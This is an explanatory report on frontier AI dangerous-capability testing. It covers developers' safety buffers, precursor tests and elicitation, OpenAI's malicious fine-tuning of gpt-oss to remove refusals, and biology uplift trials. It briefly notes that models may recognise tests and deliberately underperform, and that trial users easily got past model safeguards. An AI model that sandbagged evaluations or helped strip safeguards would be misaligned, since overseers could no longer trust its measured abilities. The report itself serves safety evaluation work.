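Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, instead required stronger safeguards whenever the company could not show that a model was far enough below the capability threshold. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that there might be "a substantial period" in which it could not rule out the risk, even though a model was not demonstrably close to the threshold. Under this rule, an inconclusive test leads to more protection. Some of that protection is likely to be unnecessary, because tests may stop ruling out the risk well before a model becomes dangerous.

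### The rules that developers have written

Published policies usually measure this distance in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a better method lets a developer get the same performance from half the computation, effective compute doubles without any extra chips. Developers can use effective compute to compare models trained in different ways, but it doesn't directly measure a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking.

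Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to account for better tools and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). The company aimed for a safety buffer of six times effective compute between the alert threshold and the danger level. A model that fell just short of the threshold in one round would be tested again after a fourfold increase, when it would still be a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 below the danger level. Anthropic wanted that margin so that training could continue safely while staff ran the tests.

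In October 2024, Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the world's most capable models had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018. The estimate is the product of 4.2 for larger training runs, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training, the last of which was an informal guess. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last about six months (12 × ln(6)/ln(35)). If tests were three months apart and took a month to run, about two months would be left for safeguards.

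The calculation uses an industry-wide average over several years. Within a single training run, effective compute can grow much faster, so the fourfold rule may require a test long before three months have passed. The policy also allowed for tighter limits later, such as testing after every doubling of effective compute once models posed greater risks.

Google's first framework, from May 2024, set a wider interval. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It intended the alarm to go off before a model came within that same distance of a capability threshold. Because the buffer matched the interval, a model that narrowly avoided triggering the alarm in one round could be almost at the capability threshold by the next, with no time reserved for testing or building safeguards.

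Google planned to pause further development or deployment if the alarm went off before safeguards were ready, or to use additional measures such as more precise tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy also relied on a pause. If a developer stops training when the alarm goes off, the unfinished model gets no closer to the danger level, and the developer can take as long as it needs to prepare safeguards. The buffer then has to cover only the testing interval and the tests themselves.

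A pause can therefore replace part of the safety buffer, so a developer that is unwilling to pause needs a larger one. But pausing is expensive, and it doesn't stop all progress toward the danger level, because competitors may carry on and users may find better ways to use models that are already public.

In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had led teams to prioritize repeated testing over thorough testing and better methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, saying the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Instead, staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold and informally forecast its scores in the next round. They were to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month, if possible.

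At 35-fold growth a year, a fourfold increase takes about 4.7 months, so that trigger would normally come before the six-month limit. If testing then took a month, less than two weeks of the old sixfold buffer would have been left. When a model was only just below a threshold, Anthropic let the executive in charge of the policy limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

The October 2024 policy also contained something close to the alert threshold in the worked timetable. For the danger that AI might automate AI research, Anthropic set an earlier checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. When a model reached this checkpoint, Anthropic aimed to have stronger security in place or nearly in place, and would start testing for the full threshold. Version 2.2 kept the checkpoint and the testing intervals, but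 Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

Google went further in April 2026, setting no fixed testing interval in version 3.1 of its framework. The company assesses a model before its first external release, then assesses later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. It sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, and may draw on expert judgement as well as test scores. If progress makes the safety buffer inadequate, Google may test more often or move the thresholds.

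| Policy | When to test | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4× effective compute and every 3 months | 6× effective compute |
| Google, May 2024 | Every 6× effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning | 6× effective compute or 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Every 4× effective compute or 6 months of accumulated improvements | No fixed size |
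| Google, April 2026 | Before the first external release and after substantial changes | No fixed size |

The flexible rules have an advantage because a fixed multiple of effective compute can suit one danger but not another. Google can also now respond to faster progress without rewriting its policy. But nobody outside the company can put Google's numbers into the condition at the start of this section and check whether the lead time is long enough. When models improve quickly, "marginally earlier" could mean a few weeks, which may be less time than the safeguards need.

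Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which mark the ability to contribute to harm that Google calls significant but not severe. They are easy to mistake for alert thresholds, which mark a lower ability on the way to severe harm. The CBRN level, for example, applies to a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to create a material risk of a significant but not severe attack. Another level applies to models that can understand their own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control.

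A model that reaches a Tracked Capability Level needs safeguards proportionate to the harm at that level, which is less severe than at the critical levels. Google reserves its most demanding requirement, a structured argument called a safety case, for the critical levels, and it defines alert thresholds only for those levels. A model that reaches the tracked level for CBRN weapons is probably closer to the critical level too, but Google does not specify how far apart the two levels are, so reaching the tracked level does not show how much lead time remains.

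METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for smaller developers, would make the buffer easier to check. Under this policy, a developer would publish two sets of scores. If a model scores below the first set, the "early warning thresholds", the developer is confident that it has not reached the dangerous level. The second set, the "hazardous capability indicators", is the developer's best estimate of how a dangerous model would score. Outsiders could then see the size of the buffer and track how far each new model has moved across it.

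The template also limits delay. METR suggests testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's abilities, it has to halt further frontier development until it can.

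## How can a test measure a danger that current models do not pose?

An early-warning test has to work on a model that is not yet dangerous. If testers give such a model the whole dangerous task, it scores zero. Its successor may also score zero, and the scores would not show that the second model had come much closer to completing the task.

Test designers can measure precursor capabilities, which are easier or component abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one. They can also build a safe version of the whole task now, run it on each new model, and watch for the first score above zero.

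### Testing the parts or the whole

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) defines precursor capabilities as "but for" skills, meaning simpler skills without which an action is impossible. In its example, a thief emptying a vault might have to find it, reach it unnoticed and open the lock, and would fail if they lacked any one of these skills. The paper places such skills along a causal path to the dangerous ability, so that testers can count how many a model has yet to master. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that every company use one shared list of these skills instead of its own loosely worded thresholds.

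The Frontier Model Forum calls a test of this kind a "bottleneck assessment". Experts identify the obstacles that stop most attackers, and testers check whether a model can remove them. The alternative is a "threat simulation assessment", in which testers act out a large part of an attack with harmless substitutes. For example, novices might carry out safe laboratory work, some with a model's help and some without. A simulation depends less on whether the experts picked the right obstacles.

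The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulation called The Last Ones, in which a model must work through an artificial computer network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to finish, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The simulation has 32 milestones, and the model earns credit for each one it reaches.

This partial credit matters because a model can improve a lot before it completes the whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model has the same chance p of getting each one right, and a single mistake ends the attempt. The chance of completing the task is then p^10.

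| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

On a task with ten steps that must all succeed, a model that improves from 50% to 70% reliability at each step has become much better, but it would probably still fail all of 20 attempts. Improving from 80% to 95% at each step raises its completion rate from 11% to 60%. Real tasks have steps of unequal difficulty and often allow second tries, but the pattern is similar. Testers who record only complete successes will see no progress for a long time and then a rapid rise.

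*Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk a Google DeepMind researcher gave when Gemini 1.5 Pro was new, describes three ways to measure partial progress. Testers can split a task into subtasks and estimate the model's chance of completing the whole task. They can let a human choose the best of several actions the model proposes at each step. If the model still fails, they can calculate the probability it assigns to a human's solution.

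Together these methods measure, in bits, how much help a model needs. Choosing among four options for the model supplies at most log₂(4) = 2 bits, so a model that needs this help at ten steps needs at most 20 bits in total. If the total falls from 60 to 40 to 20 over three generations of models, testers can see the danger approaching even though every model still fails.

### A ladder of tasks

Most sets of tests mix easy and hard tasks, which form a kind of ladder.

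| Task | What failure suggests | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: answer specialist questions | The model lacks knowledge that the project needs | Whether it can apply the knowledge, and whether a search engine would do as well |
| Troubleshooting: find the fault in a procedure that went wrong | A novice who gets stuck will stay stuck | Whether a novice would notice the problem and describe it correctly |
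| Planning: design a whole project and adapt it to the resources at hand | The user would need a plan from somewhere else | Whether the plan works in practice |
| End-to-end execution: complete a harmless version of the project | The model adds little under these conditions | Whether an attacker could also get the materials and avoid detection |

Even a troubleshooting test takes a lot of work to build. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes one that OpenAI made for biology. Experts with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures they had used that were not available online. They then introduced errors, described the results and asked what had gone wrong. Twelve other experts answered 52 of these questions so that OpenAI could compare its models' answers with theirs.

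End-to-end trials are more realistic but still differ from an attack. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a well-run trial gives participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which removes obstacles that would stop many attackers. Success can therefore overstate the danger.

Developers also have to decide which parts of the ladder to cover. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing at the critical level of ability and within a certain margin below it. Tests at the critical level help confirm a danger, while those just below it provide warning before a model reaches that level.

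### Why passing proves less than failing

Many tests of dangerous abilities can suggest that a model is safe but can't show that it is dangerous. If a project requires a certain skill and the model lacks it, the model probably can't guide anyone through the whole project. But a model that has the skill may still lack others that the project requires.

The evidence from a test can be uneven. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, and a dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time. The meaning of the result then depends on the share of harmless models that also pass.

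| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a failure | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 1.4% | 15% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 68% |

The test in the middle row is useful for ruling out danger, since failing it cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 1.4%. Passing it raises the chance only to 15%, and few companies would delay a product for that. As models improve, more harmless ones pass, and the test becomes more like the one in the top row, which gives no information about danger.

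Testers usually respond by making a harder test. When models pass the recall test, sceptics reply that knowing facts is different from solving problems, and when models go on to pass the troubleshooting test, they reply that a novice wouldn't know what to ask. Both objections are reasonable, but a model can end up passing every existing test while decision-makers still find the evidence too weak to justify an expensive response. If that model is dangerous, nobody has a test ready that would convince them.

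The remedy is for developers, governments and critics to first agree on a result that would justify costly action, such as a large randomised trial finding that novices with a model complete a harmless project far more often than novices with only the internet. They would then build that test, or something close to it, before any model could produce that result.

*Dangerous Capability Evals* conceded that Google DeepMind's own tests fell short of this standard. The researcher described them as "definitely not at the threshold" that would justify radical action, and said that the company's hacking tests lacked very difficult challenges.

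Hacking tests have since shown how quickly models can become too capable for a test to measure. In May 2026 AISI reported that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in its set of narrow hacking exercises. The longest task would take a human 12 hours. Without longer tasks, AISI could not determine where the models' reliability would start to fall.

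Harder tests have a drawback too, because failing one is weaker evidence that a model is safe. If a dangerous model would pass a test only 60% of the time, a failure in the bottom row of the table would leave a 4.5% chance of danger instead of 0.6%. A developer therefore needs easier tests to rule danger out and harder ones to confirm it.

### What harder tests cost

The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a developer can compare a new model with older ones on automated tests within days. A bottleneck assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. Threat simulations need so many people and resources that the forum doubts they are feasible for every model. It suggests running them periodically and applying the results to other models of similar ability.

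That compromise saves money, but it means the most expensive evidence is also the oldest, because a trial with human participants may take so long that newer models are released before the results are ready. Building tests early also means spending money on dangers that may never arise. For a serious threat, this is still better than waiting, because a hard test can serve several generations of models, and a developer that waits until it needs the test will have little time to build it.

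Some tasks are too dangerous to test directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, notes that testers cannot have an amateur try to build a biological weapon to see whether the attempt succeeds. They therefore have to argue that failure on a substitute, such as a set of written questions, implies failure at the real task.

Secrecy is another problem. A realistic test may contain dangerous information, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. Publishing the questions also lets them leak into the training data of later models, which could then score well from memory. But if a developer keeps everything private, outsiders can't tell whether the test was any good. A partial solution is to publish the design, the participants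 and the scores, but show the questions only to vetted reviewers.

### Do precursors really come first?

Precursor tests give a warning only if the precursor appears early enough before the danger for testers to find it. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is sceptical of current safety plans, doubt that developers can justify assuming that it will.

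In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list the assumptions a developer makes when it treats a missing precursor as a sign that the next model will be safe. The developer assumes that the dangerous ability requires the precursor, that its tests measure the precursor properly and bring out everything the model can do, and that the dangerous ability will take longer to appear after the precursor than the time between tests. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some abilities probably come in a fixed order, since a model will learn basic programming before it can write complicated software with a hidden flaw. But for most abilities, they see no good way to establish the order in advance.

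*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways the warning could fail. The precursor might appear so shortly before the dangerous ability that both arrive between two rounds of tests. Or the dangerous ability might arrive without an earlier precursor, for instance because a third factor produces both at once. A better way of prompting or equipping models could do this, since it may improve performance on easy and hard tasks together.

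AISI's results give some support to the worry about order. Newer models did better than their predecessors on average, but worse on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set. A test of one skill can therefore miss progress in another.

The criticism is weaker when the precursor is a skill that the dangerous project requires, because the danger can't arrive before the skill does. Both could still arrive at once if a single training run supplies everything that was missing. Other supposed precursors, such as good results in general science exams, only tend to accompany the danger and could well appear after it.

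A model may lack a component skill that misuse really does require, but that skill may be available elsewhere. The person misusing the model may already have it. Models can also make up for each other's weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of one model that is good at generating ideas and another that is good at carrying them out. Testers who examine each alone would find that neither overcomes every obstacle, though the two together might.

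Barnett and Thiergart also argue that evaluators may miss a route to harm. A test of one obstacle offers no protection if an attacker can avoid that obstacle. They suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that no human expert had considered. Evaluators would not test for those threats because no threat model would include them.

Barnett and Thiergart nevertheless consider misuse easier to test for than the danger of an AI system acting on its own. To assess misuse of a finished model, evaluators only need to be better than the attackers at finding harmful uses. They may manage this against amateurs, though perhaps not against states. If a dangerous ability appears without warning, a thorough test of the finished model could still detect it before release. The developer would lose its lead time but could still prevent misuse by customers.

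### Combining imperfect indicators

Defenders of precursor tests can reply that no single indicator has to be reliable. Suppose each of three tests misses 20% of the models that should cause concern, and a developer investigates whenever any test gives a warning. If the tests' errors are independent, only 0.8% of these models will get past all three (0.2³). Using three tests also produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, at least one of the three will flag 27% of them.

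The benefit of combining tests depends on how independent their errors are. Three tests that follow the same mistaken threat model will all miss the same route to harm, and the chance of a miss stays near 20%. The same happens if testers give the model too little time in all three. Combining a written test, a hacking simulation and a trial with human novices should therefore help more than combining three written tests. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests using realistic simulations to calibrate simpler tests, by checking which scores on the simpler tests go with success in the simulations.

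*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) also supports this reply. It recommends monitoring both a model's internal workings and its gradually improving behaviour, and raising the alarm only when both signals appear, because either alone gives false alarms in some conditions. It also recommends testing the alarm on training runs in which the ability cannot emerge, including some designed to cause false alarms. Researchers can use this method only if they know which internal mechanism comes before the ability. For a complex ability such as guiding a novice through a weapons project, identifying that mechanism would itself be a major research problem.

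So combining indicators answers the objection that any one precursor might appear late or not at all, but evaluators could still overlook a route to harm and would then have no indicator for it.

### When a low score reflects a weak test

All of this assumes that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested. But the model may have the ability and not show it if testers put too little work into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. They can do this in several ways.

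One way is to give the model better tools. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common type of software flaw, in which the model at first succeeded in 5% of cases. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure for using them. It succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt, and in all of them when allowed several attempts. A developer that relied on the original test would have concluded that the model was almost harmless in this respect.

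Testers can also let a model work for longer, which uses more inference compute, the computation a model performs when answering. Researchers measure this in tokens, or short pieces of text. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks in programming, mathematics, medicine, hacking and general expert knowledge. The researchers raised the token limits on the non-hacking tasks to between 10 and 1,000 times the usual level, and let models summarise earlier work and submit new answers. Scores rose substantially on several sets of tasks, and newer models generally reached higher scores at the large limits.

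AISI found that one recent model's time horizon on hacking tasks, measured at 80% reliability, rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks matter most for an early warning.

The token limit also affects how fast models seem to improve. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The sixfold difference in time horizon in AISI's example is about 2.6 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a developer using the low limit would raise the alarm about ten months late, which is longer than many safety buffers would last.

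More computation doesn't always help. On a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. In AISI's hacking tests, testers also told the models when they had succeeded. Hackers often get such feedback immediately, but laboratory workers may wait much longer, so the hacking results may not carry over to biology.

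Refusals can hide an ability completely. On one set of biology questions, the public version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer. Developers therefore keep special test versions that rarely refuse. Wallace and colleagues made one by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities.

Finally, testers can train the model further on the dangerous subject or on using tools. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure the gains from such training and from better prompts, tools and ways of choosing among answers. It measures each improvement by how much more computation the original training would have needed to match it. If a model trained with computation C performs as well after an improvement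 as an unimproved model trained with C′, the gain is C′/C.

Most of the improvements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. In one case, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on several kinds of question, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation.

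Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. Most gains applied to a narrow kind of task, so a model with a fivefold gain in arithmetic was not five times better overall. The techniques are also several years old, and developers now build many of them into their models. But the survey showed why a test of the bare model can mislead. If testers missed a fivefold gain on the relevant task, the sixfold safety buffer in Anthropic's first policy would shrink to a factor of 1.2.

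### A worst-case test of an open-weight model

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a version of the model for harmful uses, as an attacker might. Wallace and colleagues call this "malicious fine-tuning".

The researchers imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computation, who could retrain an existing model but not build one from scratch. They first trained away the model's refusals. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and to answer specialist questions, including questions about errors deliberately placed in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

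The biology scores rose substantially, largely because the model stopped refusing and could use a browser. The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in procedures. In OpenAI's tests, it did slightly better than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one set of questions and worse on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the two were about equal. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, and this comparison contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

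The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Scores on the professional puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon, and more hacking practice didn't fix these problems. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. A well-funded attacker might be able to make that many attempts in private, but making them on a live system would probably attract attention.

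The study is a much better basis for a release decision than a test of the public version. It covers an attacker with a stated budget and shows which kinds of effort made a difference. Most of its limits would lead it to underestimate the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete, that their tools were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the dangerous knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. However, they did not retrain the rival open models, so the comparison may have made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was.

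The hacking results soon became outdated. By spring 2026, McFadyen and colleagues note, a version of Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks from beginning to end. Less than a year earlier, the best model in OpenAI's study had scored zero on attacks of a similar kind, though the comparison is loose because the networks and the model were different.

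### How much can a low score rule out?

Developers use low scores as rule-out evidence that a model is below a capability threshold. Barnett and Thiergart argue that such evidence can never set an upper limit on a model's ability, because a new method might always reveal more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concedes much the same point, since "there is no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done". Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or deliberately underperform.

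For misuse, though, a developer doesn't need an absolute upper limit. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators need to consider only what human attackers could get out of the model. A test can support a narrower claim, for example that a group with a million dollars and six months could not raise the model to the dangerous level. The Google DeepMind paper suggests that developers could put more effort into elicitation than an attacker would, but says this would probably be too cautious and a poor use of effort.

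Even the narrower claim requires enough attempts to support it. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times, which is reasonable for comparing averages over many tasks. But on a single task, a model with a true success rate of 45% would fail all five attempts about 5% of the time (0.55⁵), so five failures alone can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate just below 45%. Even low success rates matter, because an attacker who can retry easily may need only one success. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and ruling out one above 1% takes about 300.

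The claim also becomes outdated, because computation gets cheaper and users discover better methods after a release. An attack that was beyond a small group's budget when the developer ran its tests may be affordable a year later. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for such improvements or giving results a limited period of validity. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't add safeguards when that period ends, so its original tests have to allow for every improvement attackers will make while the model remains useful to them.

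## What have tests of weapons assistance found?

AI models now rarely score low on written biology tests, and the leading ones answer difficult laboratory questions better than human experts, so researchers have turned to trials that measure how much people achieve with a model's help. The results range from a fourfold improvement to no clear effect, depending largely on whether participants worked at a computer or in a laboratory.

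### Written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virus research, the kind researchers usually solve from experience. Two non-profits, the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, published it in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions, many of which include images. Many of the problems came from the virologists' own experiments, and the designers tried to avoid questions a search engine could easily answer.

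According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), experts who took this and similar tests had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any source except language models and colleagues. On the virology test, each expert answered questions from their own specialism that they had not helped to write or review. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the expert baseline as 21.6%.

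That figure looks low because the scoring is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false one. If a question has six statements and someone judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, their chance of getting the whole question right is p^6. A score of 21.6% then corresponds to judging 77% of individual statements correctly, and a score of 61% to judging 92% correctly. The experts therefore knew much more than their scores suggest, and being moderately better at judging individual statements leads to a much higher score.

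Models overtook the experts quickly. AI Frontiers reports that GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts and that o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, outscored 95%. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology tests. The best score on the text-only part of the virology test rose more than fourfold between November 2022 and April 2025, by which time o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists.

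GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, scored about 61% on SecureBio's tests, nearly three times the expert baseline. It scored about the same on an updated version of the tests that is more resistant to shortcuts, so shortcuts probably explain little of its result. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, it did about three percentage points better on virology and slightly better on human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised biological knowledge.

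Models that anyone can download are not far behind. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 others on four written tests.

| Test | Expert reference score | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, text-only questions | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% |
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
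| Specialised biology | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Even the weakest of the 13 scored 48.3% on the human pathogens test, well above the expert reference. These virology scores come from the updated test without its image questions, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-6.2 Astra's 61%.

### What written scores can hide

A model's score also depends on how often it refuses to answer. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI supplies only to approved organisations, uses the weights of GPT-6 Astra without further training. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who can use it. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and answered 63.3% correctly, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and answered 78.3% correctly. Because the two models have the same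 weights, the 15-point gap reflects a difference in refusals rather than in knowledge.

Because refusals can still hide what a model knows, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 scores 85.0% on this measure, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as an indication of its High threshold. This adjustment is cautious, since the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of its scores, so the 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra covers only the questions that the model answered.

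Tools affect scores too. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's published result on the specialised biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%. The model had been able to search the web, while the models it was compared with had not. The correction was small, but almost as large as the improvement in virology between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why written tests no longer rule out danger

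A developer can't use these tests to rule out weapons assistance from a model that scores nearly three times as high as the experts. But a high score does not show that a novice could turn the model's answers into a working result.

A commentary in AI Frontiers draws a stronger conclusion from the virology scores. It argues that only a few hundred people have had top-level training in virology, and that models offering the same skills to hundreds of millions of people raise the risk by orders of magnitude. This assumes that a model that answers questions well also passes on the skill, and it leaves out other things an attacker needs, such as equipment and materials. In a 2024 study, OpenAI found that dangerous instructions were easier to get online than it had expected. Since bioterrorism was still rare, OpenAI concluded that attackers were more likely held back by limited access to laboratories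 and expertise.

The commentary argues more convincingly that a threshold on a written test can be far too high even when every current model scores below it. If a company sets its threshold above the scores of today's best models, a real virologist taking the same test would also fall below it, and the company would have to class that person as no cause for concern.

Developers have begun to use other kinds of test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several from that system card, which is OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and safeguards. In one, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model must predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. Another tests whether the model can invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. An outside company also measured how much of a simulated laboratory project,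 using harmless organisms, the model could carry out alone.

Unpublished results are a good choice because the model can't have memorised them. But OpenAI calls its two tests exploratory, and with only 21 results, a few lucky predictions could noticeably change the score. These tests also measure what a model can do by itself or for a capable scientist, so researchers have to run studies with novices to find out how much it helps them.

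### OpenAI's 2024 trial

OpenAI published an early trial of this kind in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. All participants researched five written tasks covering different stages of creating a biological threat. Each task concerned a different process and agent, so nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon.

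Biosecurity specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which came from the GPT-4 group. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

| Measure | Gain for experts with GPT-4 | Gain for students with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

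None of the differences was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. GPT-4 did not make participants faster or change how difficult they found the tasks. OpenAI also counted the answers that scored at least 8 for accuracy, its threshold for concern. On almost every task, more people reached that threshold with GPT-4, but these differences were not significant either.

OpenAI used a strict standard of significance because it made 50 comparisons, covering five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants. If GPT-4 had no effect and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, assuming the comparisons were independent. To prevent this, OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.1%.

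The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. With 25 people in each group and a significance threshold of 0.1%, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of human performance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison.

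OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that the result was too weak to be conclusive. It added that conventional statistics mainly guard against false alarms, although missing a real effect may do far more harm when testing for a dangerous ability. It also said it did not know how large an increase in score would be dangerous. A more sensitive trial could have shown that the 0.88-point increase was real, but OpenAI would still have had to decide whether it was large enough to be dangerous.

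Experts and students in the trial used different versions of GPT-4, so their results don't show that models help experts more than students. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. GPT-4 also had no browsing or data-analysis tools, and each participant had only one five-hour session.

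RAND, a research organisation, had published a similar study six days earlier. Its participants worked in red teams, and for much longer than OpenAI's did. RAND concluded that the language models of the time did not increase access to dangerous information. OpenAI suggested that its larger sample, different scoring and unrestricted version of GPT-4 might explain why it saw a slight gain and RAND saw none. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because today's models are much more capable than the ones they used.

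### A fourfold gain at the computer

Newer models had a much larger effect in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at SecureBio and Scale AI. The novices used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and could consult several at once. The tasks came from eight sets of difficult biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

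Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the eight sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of those four. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with potential for misuse.

The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with the models' help. Some participants must have lost or rejected correct answers, or failed to ask for them. Testing the models alone would therefore have overestimated what these novices could achieve with them, even on written questions.

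This trial is strong evidence that novices can use models to answer hard questions, but a question-and-answer task is where a model should help most. The participant can pass on the model's answer, and the test measures the same skill that the model has already shown in written tests. The trial was also small. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternately with and without models, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. Some had experience testing language models. A few participants found questions from two public tests online, and the researchers ended data collection on one of those tests early.

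### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the organisation Active Site ran in a physical laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects.

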